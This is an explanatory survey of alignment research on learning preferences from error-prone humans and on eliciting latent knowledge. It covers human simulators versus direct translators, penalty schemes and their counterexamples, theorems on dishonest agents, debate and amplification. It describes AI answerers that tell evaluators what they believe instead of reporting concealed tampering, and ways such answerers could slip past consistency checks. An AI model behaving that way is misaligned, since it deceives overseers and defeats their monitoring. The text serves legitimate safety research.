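The method describes a person by a set of numbers θ, which covers their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their type, the strength of their discounting, and how randomly they act. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible person after a series of actions a:

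P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ).

Evans and colleagues gave the program three episodes in which someone ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A learner that doesn't model temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The full method, which does model temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because in the second episode they went out of their way to avoid the donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

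The method thus reproduced people's uncertainty fairly well. It is harder to say whether it was right, because there was no real diner whose tastes could be checked. Evans and colleagues used human opinion as the standard, which is awkward for a method meant to correct human judgement, and they listed finding an alternative as a priority.

### Using known goals to find false beliefs

If researchers know what someone is trying to do, they can learn about the person's beliefs from a strange action. For example, if they know that a commuter only wants to arrive quickly, a long walk to avoid a bridge suggests that the commuter expects trouble there.

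Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into an algorithm. They assume that a person acts almost optimally according to their own beliefs about how actions change the world, which may be wrong. Given a person's actions in tasks with known goals, the algorithm searches for the beliefs, T, that make those actions most probable. It then holds T fixed and infers the person's goals in new tasks.

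A person's beliefs can remain ambiguous even when their goal is known. If someone always steers towards one landing site, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets, because no single belief of that kind can explain the person's actions in all of them. They also tried assuming that the person's idea of how the world works is close to how it really works.

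In a simulated grid, a standard learner that assumed a person's beliefs were correct failed to learn the person's rewards when those beliefs were false. The same learner recovered the rewards accurately after first estimating the beliefs from known tasks. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together from the start did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

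Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their play made more sense for a slower version of the game. It then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

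This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they matched the players' real beliefs, which nobody could observe. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. In tasks of this kind, the algorithm had to estimate at most seven numbers, far fewer than it would need to describe a person's beliefs about the world.

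### Planners that stop early

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a person who searches for a plan only until a random budget runs out. The person then carries out the most promising partial plan and starts planning again when it ends or something unexpected happens. While searching, they usually explore options that seem to offer a short route to the goal, judged by the distance covered so far plus a rough guess at the distance left.

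To infer a goal, the program keeps a collection of guesses, each a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every observed action, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit, drops the poor ones and extends the rest. It never has to work out the perfect plan for every possible goal.

In one of the paper's puzzles, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Reaching it requires collecting two other keys first, but the player uses the first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. An observer who assumes the player plans well has trouble explaining this, because a good planner who wanted the blue gem wouldn't have wasted the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program infers that the player wanted the blue gem and didn't look far enough ahead. Across a variety of planning problems, the program was more accurate than a standard Bayesian method, often with far less computation,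 and its guesses were closer to those of human observers.

The program had a list of possible goals and a correct description of each puzzle's rules. It distinguished short-sighted planning from unusual goals, but that distinction doesn't cover a player with a false belief about the keys.

### Learning the biases themselves

All these methods rely on a researcher to choose the right kind of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which predicts what a person would do given a map and a reward function.

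Two experiments tested ways round the impossibility theorem. In the first, a neural network learned how a demonstrator plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known. The network started by imitating a perfect planner, and then adjusted its model of the demonstrator's planning and its estimates of the rewards together. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in every task.

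The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on a 14 × 14 grid. Six chose the action they judged best. One of these was a perfect planner, and the other five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. The remaining six agents were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy planning | Learn from known rewards | Start from perfect planning, then learn |
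|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Perfect with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Naive about temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the biases gave the best averages, but the network planned imprecisely, which lowered the results more than most of the biases did. When the network was replaced with an exact calculation suited to a perfect demonstrator, the result for that demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The result stayed above 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, although the calculation ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well on these grids just from where the demonstrator ends up, which would make the grids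 a lenient test of systematic error. With the noisy version of the perfect demonstrator, the exact calculation's result was only 8.7%.

The results also illustrated the impossibility theorem. When the network adjusted the planner and the rewards together without starting from perfect planning, its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect planning. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with useless rewards.

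### People who are still learning

In the work described so far, the person's errors stay the same. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like. An example is a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

One version assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn the best choice by copying whatever the person did last. If the person's total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). But the observer can't learn how much better the best choice is. Someone who always picks thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or may like all genres equally.

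The other version assumes that the person chooses according to the standard preference model, with probabilities that depend on their current estimates of each option's value, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then use the model to infer how much more the person likes thrillers than comedies from how often they pick each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on the observer's total error. If the person learns at a typical rate, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so quadrupling the number of choices about halves the average error. The corresponding bounds for two other measures of error remain conjectures.

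The person's occasional choices of comedies reveal how much they like comedies. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds something similar with a systematic bias. In one of its examples, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so the move reveals nothing about their value. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer which reward is larger. An error can therefore make someone's goals easier to infer, if the observer knows what kind of error it is.

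These proofs cover mistakes that go away with experience, but not mistakes that persist, as when the commuter never tries the bridge and so never finds out that it is open.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré apply the idea to feedback. If someone approves of a robot hand's behaviour because they think it has grasped a ball, a learner that models this belief can treat the approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for what the hand actually did.

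They describe events by features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Write λ(ξ) for the list of features that a course of events ξ really has, and ε(o) for the features the evaluator believes are present after observing o. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and r lists these values. Then

true value = r · λ(ξ), and the evaluator's score = r · ε(o),

where the dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. A belief model, in the sense of Lang and Forré, consists of the set of features, the two functions λ and ε, and the set of values the evaluator might hold.

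Suppose an evaluator scores two programs. Both work and both have a security hole, but the evaluator notices only the hole in the second. They give the first program 3 and the second −5. The programs have the same features, so a learner without a model of the evaluator's beliefs might give both the average score, −1. A learner that correctly models what the evaluator noticed attributes 3 to working and −8 to a security hole. It then gives both programs −5, which corrects the first score.

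The correction works only if someone has noticed a security hole at least once. Without the second program, the scores would fit any value for security holes, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores determine the true value of events. A model is complete whenever every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator at some point believed they saw. So evaluators can miss a kind of problem most of the time, as long as they sometimes recognise it.

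Nobody can list all the features a real person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute model will do. One belief model covers another if, for any values the evaluator might hold under the other model, it has some list of values that gives the same true values and the same scores. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, any values in it that fit the scores will also give the true values.

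A large neural network might provide such a model. Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the network's versions of λ and ε, written in its own internal features. Suppose some matrix Ψ converts the network's features into the person's, so that Ψλ̂ = λ and Ψε̂ = ε. Now give the network's features the values r̂ = Ψᵀr. Then

r̂ · λ̂ = r · Ψλ̂ = r · λ,

and the same steps work for ε̂. For example, if the network has separate features for leaked passwords and unchecked inputs, and the person calls both "security holes", then r̂ gives −8 to each. Ψ does a similar job to the translation map c, but nobody has to find it. It only has to exist, because the learner fits r̂ directly to the scores.

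The finer features can increase ambiguity. If evaluators have noticed unchecked inputs but never a leaked password, the person's own model determines the value of both, but the network's model leaves the value of a leaked password undetermined. Lang and Forré prove in general that a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the one it covers.

Researchers have found many human concepts in networks' internal states by linear methods, which is some evidence that Ψ could exist. ε̂, which has to contain the evaluator's mistakes, is harder to obtain. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt may change what a network writes without changing what it represents internally, as other researchers have found when networks state falsehoods.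 The simplest case is when the missing information is hidden from everyone. Developers could then show the network only what the evaluator saw while it learns r̂, and the full events afterwards. The paper contains proofs and small worked examples, but no experiment on a trained network.

### Changing the question instead

Developers can also keep the assumed model and try to make people's answers fit it. Lang and Forré cite work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) on influencing evaluators so that their choices follow a theoretical model.

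To see why this might help, suppose people compare two driving clips. In the first, the car earns 3 points and ends in a dead end. In the second, it earns 1 point and ends at a junction from which it can easily earn 10 more. The standard preference model counts only the points earned within each clip, so with β = 1 it predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first. But people who think about what happens next will compare 3 with 11, and almost all of them will choose the second. A learner using this model would then wrongly infer that something within the second clip was very valuable.

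A clearer question, such as which car drove better during the clip, could bring the answers closer to the model without changing what anyone values. It would not help an evaluator who has missed a security hole or believes that an open bridge is closed, because they would still lack the relevant fact.

### What a wrong error model costs

A learner with the wrong error model can become more confident in a false conclusion as it sees more data. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this with Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. A perfect planner would write the paper on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. A learner that assumed perfect planning plus some noise was very confident after six days that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finished it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly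 its original estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

An assistant using the first learner might have cancelled the paper on day seven. But hyperbolic discounting can also be the wrong explanation. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

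Testing the learner's predictions may not reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict all 100, but if its model of how the person plans is slightly wrong and it mispredicts two days, it will score 98 and look worse.

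## Which answering rule training selects

Suppose developers could remove every human error and train an AI only on correct labels. The direct translator reports what the AI believes, and the human simulator predicts what a person would say. Both would get the same score on every training clip, because they agree wherever people are right.

The two rules disagree about the looped recording, but developers who can't tell that the feed is a loop can't label that clip correctly. Better-informed labellers can catch more such cases, as the next section discusses, but as long as there are some they can't catch, both rules will fit the data equally well.

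Training favours the simulator when some labels are wrong, because the simulator reproduces those errors and the translator doesn't. If every label is correct, the two rules do equally well, and the outcome depends on which one the learning process tends to find.

### Counting bits

Simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning process to prefer rules with short descriptions, might break the tie. As before, suppose that each extra bit in a rule's description halves its starting probability. In 2021 Christiano used invented figures to show why this might favour the simulator.

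| Part of the system | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| World model | N | N |
| Way of answering questions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total bits | N + 1,000 | N + 10,000 |

The length of the world model, N, is very large, perhaps a trillion bits, but both rules need the same model, so N cancels out. If that model is good enough to predict people, it already contains what they would answer, and the simulator only has to look this up. The translator has to specify which of the AI's internal states count as a cat, a room, blackmail and everything else people might ask about. With these figures, the translator is 9,000 bits longer, which makes it 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

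The calculation is only a model of neural networks' biases, because training doesn't literally select the shortest program. But it lets us compare a bias with a number of labelling errors. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, and each rule gives its own answer a probability of 99% and the alternative 1%. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by 99, or about 6.6 bits, so 151 wrong labels would cancel the translator's advantage.

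For this reason Christiano and colleagues treated the bias as the more basic problem. Perfect labels won't help if the learner favours the simulator, but a learner that favours the translator can tolerate some errors in them. Developers can also reduce those errors by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another one is better.

### Making the translation pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to remove the translator's disadvantage. The translator's 10,000 bits partly repeat information already in the AI's world model, which contains people who understand the language. If the learner specified the language first, it could save bits when describing those people.

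The proposed model has one world model and two "heads", or ways of producing an answer. One head translates and the other predicts what a person would say. The learner builds the model in three steps:

1. It specifies half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 bits.
2. It specifies both heads, which takes 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 bits.
3. It fills in the rest of the world model, but considers only versions in which the two heads agree on every question in a set of correctly labelled examples.

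The third step would normally take another N/2 bits, but it takes fewer because the condition narrows the options. For example, picking out one item from 1,024 takes 10 bits, but only 3 if you already know that it is in a particular group of 8. Knowing the group saves 7 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024/8.

Here the items are possible ways to complete the world model, and each includes an account of how people talk. In most of them, people use words in ways that don't match the translating head. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ matches, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

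(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This is the same as for the plain human simulator. It relies on the assumption that a randomly chosen account of people is about as likely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen translating head.

The proposal only restores the tie, and Christiano didn't expect it to do more. To break the tie, he suggested adding examples that ordinary labellers get wrong and a more careful process gets right. Suppose predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits. A model that translates with its main head and predicts ordinary labels with its other head still takes N + 1,000 bits, while he estimated that a model whose main head predicts the careful process takes at least N + 2,000. He called the assumptions behind this comparison somewhat heroic. One is that the translator never disagrees with a label in the training set.

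### Other uses for the same discount

The condition in the third step is powerful. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which grew out of work with Christiano, describes several other models that also exploit it.

One of them replaces the agreement test with a test of prediction, for example that the first part of each training video must be enough to predict the rest. This test is short to state, but only a very good world model can pass it, so it saves a huge number of bits. A defender of the proposal could impose both tests, but a world model good enough to pass the prediction test probably already describes people who use language correctly. If the world model fixes 9,900 of the 10,000 bits, the agreement test saves only the remaining 100, while the translating head still takes 10,000, so the simulator is again shorter.

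The prediction test works because the condition applies to the training data, which carry information about the world. A natural repair is to require the heads to agree on all possible inputs, except for questions that people wouldn't understand, but this has a problem that the post calls "rocks for brains" and considers basically fatal. The learner can fill in the missing half of the world model with people who understand nothing. Every question then falls under the exception, so the heads never have to agree and there is no saving to offset the translator's added complexity. The post suggests requiring agreement only on a set of basic facts, which someone would have to define without referring to the model of people.

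### When the concepts do not match

Ontology mismatch may defeat the proposal in a different way. So far the simulator has used the AI's predictions of people. It could instead use the indirect map c*, which goes through the footage. Using c* requires a description of the human world model W, but not of the direct map c.

Christiano therefore compared two ways of specifying the system. The first specifies c, which together with the AI's own model mostly determines W, so specifying W takes few extra bits. The second specifies W directly and saves some bits by requiring W and the AI's model to describe the same world, for instance by predicting similar observations in ordinary situations.

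The second way may well be shorter. People may have found W by looking for a simple picture that predicts everyday experience. If so, a search for short descriptions that pass the same test should specify W in few bits. There is no similar reason to expect c to be short. If c takes 50,000 bits and W takes 30,000, the simulator is 20,000 bits shorter. Christiano found this argument plausible but shaky, and wanted to check it on concrete examples.

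### An example from the Game of Life

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In an example by Christiano and colleagues, the AI knows these rules and keeps track of every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain what they see with a short list of objects, including these:

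| Object | Live cells | What people know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random; appears when two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still; active areas become stable on 10% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally; active areas emit one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column; active areas emit one on 0.1% of steps |

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to appear at a certain place and time. The direct translator stores the exact arrangement of cells that makes up a D, and adds up the probabilities of the AI's possible histories in which that arrangement appears there. The human simulator takes each history, calculates the counts a person would see, and works out from the table's rules how likely the person would think a D is.

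The translator's list of arrangements is short when the objects are small. A D fits in a box of three cells by three, so nine bits are enough to describe it. If a D were instead an irregular pattern filling a box of 1,000 by 1,000, the translator would need about a million bits to store it. The human description would hardly change, because the number 5 takes three binary digits to write and a number close to a million takes only 20. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore the longer rule, and it may also be slower, since it has to check every cell in the pattern.

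The AI's world model stays simple, with rules that fit in two or three sentences, so a simple world model doesn't guarantee a simple translation. However, the example works only if the patterns have no short description, and a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves may have one. For instance, "the smallest pattern that travels diagonally" identifies the real five-cell D without listing any cells. A translator could store that phrase and search for the pattern, but the search would take computing time. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that the translator could be longer.

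An earlier version, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021), shows how the human simulator would answer incorrectly. People distinguish "still life", which never changes, from "soup", which changes unpredictably, and they protect something important with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup whose cell count stays constant. A person who sees only cell counts would say that the wall is intact, and so would the human simulator, while the translator would report soup.

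### Penalties on the wrong rule

If the natural bias of the learning process favours the simulator, developers could try to change it. They could train the system to minimise

answering error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. When the labels are perfect, both rules have the same error, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that the simulator would always incur more of, and found a counterexample to each candidate.

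The first candidate was complexity. A simulator of human reasoning has to contain the whole human world model, while a translator only needs a mapping from each human concept to the AI's model. But the AI's model can keep growing while the human model stays the same size. If the AI represents a room as atoms, or as the fields that underlie atoms, a rule for counting the people in it could become longer than a description of human reasoning. This could happen even if developers trained the answerer only on that kind of question.

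Christiano and colleagues next considered penalising computation time. The simulator has to infer what is going on from the footage, while the translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached. But in an AI model with 10¹³ variables, finding the relevant conclusions might take longer than reasoning like a person. Some inferences are too hard for any simulator to make in a reasonable time, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but these don't help because the translator probably couldn't make them either. Developers would need training questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning and quick to answer by translation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a set of questions exists, and thought this approach more hopeful than penalising complexity.

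A third penalty uses the order of the AI's computations. An AI that predicts video first computes what happens, then the picture. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the AI has computed the theft, but the simulator can answer only after the AI has computed whether the rip will show. Developers could therefore penalise an answerer for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, so that reading "downstream" variables such as the finished picture brings a larger penalty.

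The counterexample to this penalty is a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. An answerer could save time by saying "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut causes no errors in training, where people are always right. With the careful thief, the answerer would quickly say "safe" and might be wrong.

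Christiano and colleagues also considered checking answers against each other. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in a computer's memory, which looks harmless but often corrupts the camera. For these plans, the AI gives a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People would put both chances at 1%. The diamond looks safe if either happens, so the AI expects it to look safe about half the time.

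A translator reports probabilities of 49% and 1% for the two explanations and treats them as independent. The simulator models a person who sees a safe-looking diamond half the time and finds both explanations equally likely, so it reports about 25% for each. It also reports that the two almost never happen together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A penalty on such strange correlations would favour the translator.

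A dishonest answerer could get round this check by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them until the correlation disappears. It would need to know where human predictions go wrong, but it might learn this with little computation from a model only twice the size of the human one, without consulting the AI's full model. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterargument was far from decisive, and they did not conclude that every penalty must fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some training method works regardless of how the AI's world model turns out.

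### Two theorems about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states part of this argument mathematically. It describes the AI's situation as variables linked by cause and effect. Y is the fact someone asks about, such as whether there is a cat in the room. E is the answer an evaluator believes is correct, and D is the answer the AI chooses after observing o, which includes the question. The AI gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

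By their definition, an answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the AI considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who is usually right but is mistaken this time. An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. The set of situations used in training is 𝒮, and the true probabilities in situation σ are P_σ.

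The first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. This means that for some σ in 𝒮 and some observation o,

argmax_y P_σ(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P_σ(Y = y | o),

where argmax_y picks out the most probable value. In words, the AI's observations make one answer most likely to be true and another most likely to be what the evaluator believes. The theorem states that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator.

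For example, in the clips where a shadow misled 70% of judges into seeing a cat, an AI that knows about the shadow is rewarded 70% of the time if it answers "cat" and 30% of the time if it answers "no cat", so a capable AI answers "cat". In the clear clips, where each judge made a random mistake 10% of the time, the true answer is rewarded 90% of the time, so a dishonest answer would earn less reward. The same would be true if a shadow misled only 40% of judges.

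The proof follows the same reasoning. The reward is highest when the AI gives the evaluator's most probable answer, which is not the answer most likely to be true where there is a learnable mistake. To show that the AI has learned this, Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem that sufficiently robust agents must have learned an accurate causal model of their environment. The AI therefore gives an answer that is less probable under its learned model than the alternative.

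The second theorem covers evaluators who make no such mistakes in training. Suppose the two most probable values are the same for every σ in 𝒮 but differ in some situation σ̃ outside 𝒮. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on 𝒮, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

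To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals:

- U gives 1 if D is the value of Y most likely to be true given o, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ gives 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

Throughout training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere does as well as an honest one. An indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. In σ̃ the two goals have different best answers, and this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. In the camera example, 𝒮 could contain only live feeds, and σ̃ would be the looped recording.

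### What the theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. There is then no ontology mismatch and nothing to translate, yet the simulator is still possible. So a mismatch can make the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause. However, with shared variables an honest rule can be as short as looking up the variable in the question and reporting its most probable value. A simplicity bias might then favour honesty, but the second theorem rules this out by assuming indifference.

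They also assume that feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour and on things the developers can observe, since nobody can reliably read the AI's beliefs. They state in the abstract that no training strategy of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem is narrower because it also requires indifference. A learner that receives feedback only on its behaviour can still favour one rule over another because of how the learner is built. The second theorem establishes that perfect scores alone can't assure developers that they have an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how likely the simulator is.

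The first theorem has a stronger conclusion but requires exact optimality. If one label in 10,000 is predictably wrong, an honest agent that knows the truth would still match 99.99% of the labels, but it would not count as robustly capable. Real training often stops short of exact optimality, so the theorem is better evidence about what unlimited optimisation would select than about what a particular training run will produce. It also requires the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

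### Ways round the argument

The bit-counting argument fails if translation is simple. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* calls it very plausible that an ordinary simplicity bias already treats the two rules about equally. An AI that models people must represent a good deal about how their words relate to the world, and the translator could reuse this. The post gives two cases in which it couldn't. If the AI models people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of their words. If it models their language together with their biases, the simplest thing to copy would include their mistakes, and the translator would become another simulator.

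There may also be shorter ways to specify c than listing what every concept corresponds to. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, might be enough to find the right concept in the AI's model. Everything else people know about diamonds would then serve as a check. But a human simulator would also give answers that fit these facts, so developers would still need some way to exclude it from the search.

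Another reply is that real learners aren't indifferent between equally good rules, because their architecture, training procedure and earlier learning all affect which one they find. This is a fair objection to applying the second theorem directly, but it doesn't show which rule a learner will favour. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using only code that an engineer can label correctly, and then give it code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training data don't determine whether the model will report those faults or miss them as the engineer would. A later section covers experiments that can test which happens.

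Methods that look inside the model avoid the theorem's premise, because their feedback depends on more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues name this as a direction for future work. In the simplest case, researchers would find a single unit in the network that tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and read it directly. They would have to check that the unit doesn't instead track whether people think the diamond is there, perhaps by looking at how it relates to other units. Christiano and colleagues warn that this gets much harder when a human concept is a complicated function of the network's internal states. With enough freedom to choose the function, a researcher or program could construct the expected concept out of almost anything. Researchers would then need a rule for choosing the right interpretation, and it would probably rely on the same kinds of penalty and consistency check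 as before.

Developers who had to act without a solution could train many answerers, with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend this because an answerer that does well in training but fails later most likely fails by saying what a person would say. If one answerer reports something a person would have missed, its report therefore deserves more weight than reassurance from the majority. This reasoning fails if developers reward any answerer for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

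## Whether more time, tools and AI help make judgements ideal

A human simulator and a direct translator give different answers only where people are wrong. Developers could therefore try to reduce people's errors before training on their judgements, by giving them more information, more time or help from AI systems. Christiano and colleagues examined three increasingly ambitious versions of this idea. For each, they assumed it works as well as it possibly could, then looked for an answering rule that would match every improved label and still fail to report tampering.

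### Labels from the person who made the plan

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, sometimes tampers with the camera, and labels the result. A rule that predicts what an onlooker would say then makes errors on the training data, but the direct translator doesn't.

The counterexample is the simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses a person could think of. It can catch the operator's tampering because the operator and the onlooker have the same world model and differ only in which ideas occurred to them. On the training data, it fails only where the AI's predictions miss the tampering, and the translator would also be wrong in those cases. Perfect inference over a whole human world model would take far too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues let the rule do as much inference as it can.

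This rule gives the ideal-inference answer, or something close to it. Training therefore now yields what people would say if they reasoned well, which is what an optimist would want from this strategy. But the rule still misses the transistor attack, because the attack relies on a fact that no person knows.

### Adding to what people understand

If the person's world model lacks something, developers can try to add it. People extend their own models by reading, studying and running experiments, and AI assistants might do this work much faster. Developers would need assistants they could trust. Two proposals for training such assistants are also ways to approximate considered judgement.

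In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes these to AI assistants, which can split them again until a person can check each piece. Developers then train a new assistant to directly give the answers that the person and the old assistants reached together, and repeat the process. To find out whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the person could ask a different assistant to investigate each of the hundred weaknesses. The combined answer approximates what the person would say after a hundred separate investigations.

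In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If one of them claims that the thief used a particular weakness, the judge only has to check that weakness. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Both approximations can fail. For example, a breakdown may contain a question that no assistant can answer, and a person can't always tell such a breakdown from a good one without checking every branch.

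Christiano and colleagues set such problems aside and assumed that the assistants do science well and report it honestly. Their second counterexample is that explaining what the vault AI knows may be more expensive than training it. The AI learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone could explain the adjustments. They suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, could cost far more to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that adds only a little to the cost of the original AI, so the budget might run out before the assistants had passed on everything the AI knows. A rule that reasons within the best human model the budget allows would then match all the labels, but miss any tampering that can be recognised only with the knowledge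 they hadn't passed on.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* replies that this objection is about how expensive these methods are, not how reliable. Someone guarding a diamond can buy the more expensive system, or use debates to choose the vault's actions in the first place. This is a good answer for a diamond but a weaker one where developers compete, as the post acknowledges, because a company that spends several times as much on explanations may lose to one that doesn't. The objection is limited to expense because Christiano and colleagues had already granted that the methods would be reliable.

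### Searching for better human beliefs

The third strategy uses imitative generalisation to search directly for the change to human beliefs that makes people's predictions most accurate. Christiano proposed the method, and Beth Barnes explains it with an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Suppose developers have a set of dog photographs, D, labelled by breed, and want labels for a second set, D\*. Their labellers know what dogs look like but can't name the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, but some in D\* are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D, but people find the first far more plausible.

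Imitative generalisation uses this preference to choose between them. It searches for a text Z, such as a guide to recognising breeds, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every photo x and label y in D. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the guide before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would give to label y for photo x if they took the guide as true. The procedure has four steps:

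1. People judge how plausible various guides are, and how likely various labels would be if a guide were true. Developers train networks to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A program uses these networks to search for the best guide, Z\*.
3. As the search moves to new guides, people judge some of those too, and developers retrain the networks so that they stay accurate.
4. People use Z\* to label a sample of D\*, and a network learns to predict their labels for the rest.

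Suppose people find the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, an advantage of 6.9 in natural logarithms. If the description gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each husky photo and the rule gives it 0.99, the rule gains 0.041 per photo. The description is still more probable after 100 photos, when the rule has gained 4.1, but the rule is more probable after 200, when it has gained 8.2. Human judgements of plausibility therefore decide between explanations only when they fit the data about equally well.

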